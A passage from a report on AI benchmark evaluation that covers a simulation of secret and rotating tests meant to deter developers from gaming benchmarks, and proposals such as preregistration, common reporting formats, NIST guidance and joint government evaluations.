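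Truong and colleagues tried this in a simulation built from 48 AI models' results on 13,542 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. They extracted eight underlying skills and gave the evaluator only tasks that used four of them. Under random testing, a simulated developer that knew about all eight skills and had enough sample tasks came close to the best outcome, but it never did with a published list. Over 200 rounds, the loss kept growing without updates, but peaked and then fell with them. Publishing many tasks and rarely changing them was the worst combination, and they say many benchmarks work this way by default.

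The result depends on what developers believe, which is hard to measure. A developer that is sure the test is only in English won't work on Swahili, however random the draw. Updating is slow in practice too, since HELM, a well-known collection of benchmarks, added only about 20 in five years. The paper's formula for the best number of tasks also leads to impractical advice:

k = σρN / (√(ρN) − σ)

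Here σ is the standard deviation of task scores and ρ is the share of the test that the evaluator corrects each round. With 400 tasks, ρ = 0.1, and a model equally likely to pass or fail each task (σ = 0.5), the formula gives three or four tasks a round. The resulting score would have a standard error of at least 25 points, too large for any leaderboard to use.

The theorems support secret and changing tests, but they don't show how well random checks would deter exaggeration, because in the game the evaluator runs every test and the developer can't misreport a score.

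### Proposals that would reduce the need for correction

Better data would leave less to correct. The main proposals deal with different errors.

| Proposal | What it would reduce | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Registering tests in advance | Selective release | Tests that a developer never registers |
| Common reporting formats | Mismatched pairs | Bias in the scores themselves |
| Shared testing practices | Accidental differences between testers | Developers' choice of what to publish |
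| Jointly run evaluations | Developer bias on the tests they cover | The joint testers' own lean |
| Government tests on secret data | Contamination | Abilities outside the tests |

*PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, sets out a registration procedure in which the evaluator writes down the goals, design and analysis plan, registers them before running any tests, and explains any later changes. The paper points out that leading developers' system cards don't show whether other tests were run but not reported. Most jurisdictions require drug companies to register trials, but AI developers face no such general requirement. Reuel and colleagues found no link to a registered plan for any of the 635 benchmarks in their collection.

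Developers may not want to reveal plans for an unreleased model. They could instead publish a hash, a short code computed from the plan that no longer matches if anyone edits the text. *PRML tamper-evident pre-commitment for AI evaluation claims*, one individual's proposal, aims to make such commitments checkable, but acknowledges that almost nobody uses them yet. A hash alone wouldn't stop a developer from registering ten plans and revealing the one that worked out best, so the register would also have to show how many plans each company had filed.

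Common reporting formats require less of developers, who already know their own settings. *STREAM (ChemBio)* proposes a reporting standard for tests of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities, developed with 23 experts from government, companies and elsewhere. NIST has also drafted general templates for documenting models and datasets, and took comments on them until September 2026, according to CADE's *NIST seeks public feedback on draft guidance for AI documentation*. These formats would mostly help with the matching step.

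NIST's draft AI 800-2 gives voluntary guidance on benchmark evaluation, from choosing benchmarks to reporting results. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced it in January 2026, and no final version seems to have appeared. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) supports the draft's suggestions that evaluators consider publishing full transcripts and results for each question. With results for each question, analysts could also check that two testers used the same questions. The Princeton researchers want repeated runs to be a basic requirement, because agents often succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. In their own tests of 14 models, they ran each task five times.

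In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government institutes from nine countries and the EU, published *Best Practice* (2026), based partly on the NIST draft. *Best Practice* recommends grading all models in the same way, but allows different prompts when the aim is to find each model's best performance. It also recommends that evaluators who refine their setup record each change, the reason for it and its effect on the results. Analysts could use these records to look for herding. However, the guidance doesn't cover the problems particular to agent tests, where the harness matters most.

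Governments are also producing more independent results. In July 2026, NIST launched a programme that grades models on data their developers haven't seen (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). It starts with models that handle both images and text (PYMNTS, *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*). A week later, the White House completed a voluntary framework for testing models' hacking ability (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). If only developers who expect good results take part, the gaps measured for them may not apply to other developers.

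UK AISI and CAISI published their joint assessment of Kimi K3 a week after the model's release. Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, and completed a simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts. But a joint evaluation produces one set of scores, so an analyst can't use it to estimate how much the two institutes' results would differ. If each institute also ran a few of the same tests separately, with its own harness, the results would provide some of the overlap that a corrected index needs.
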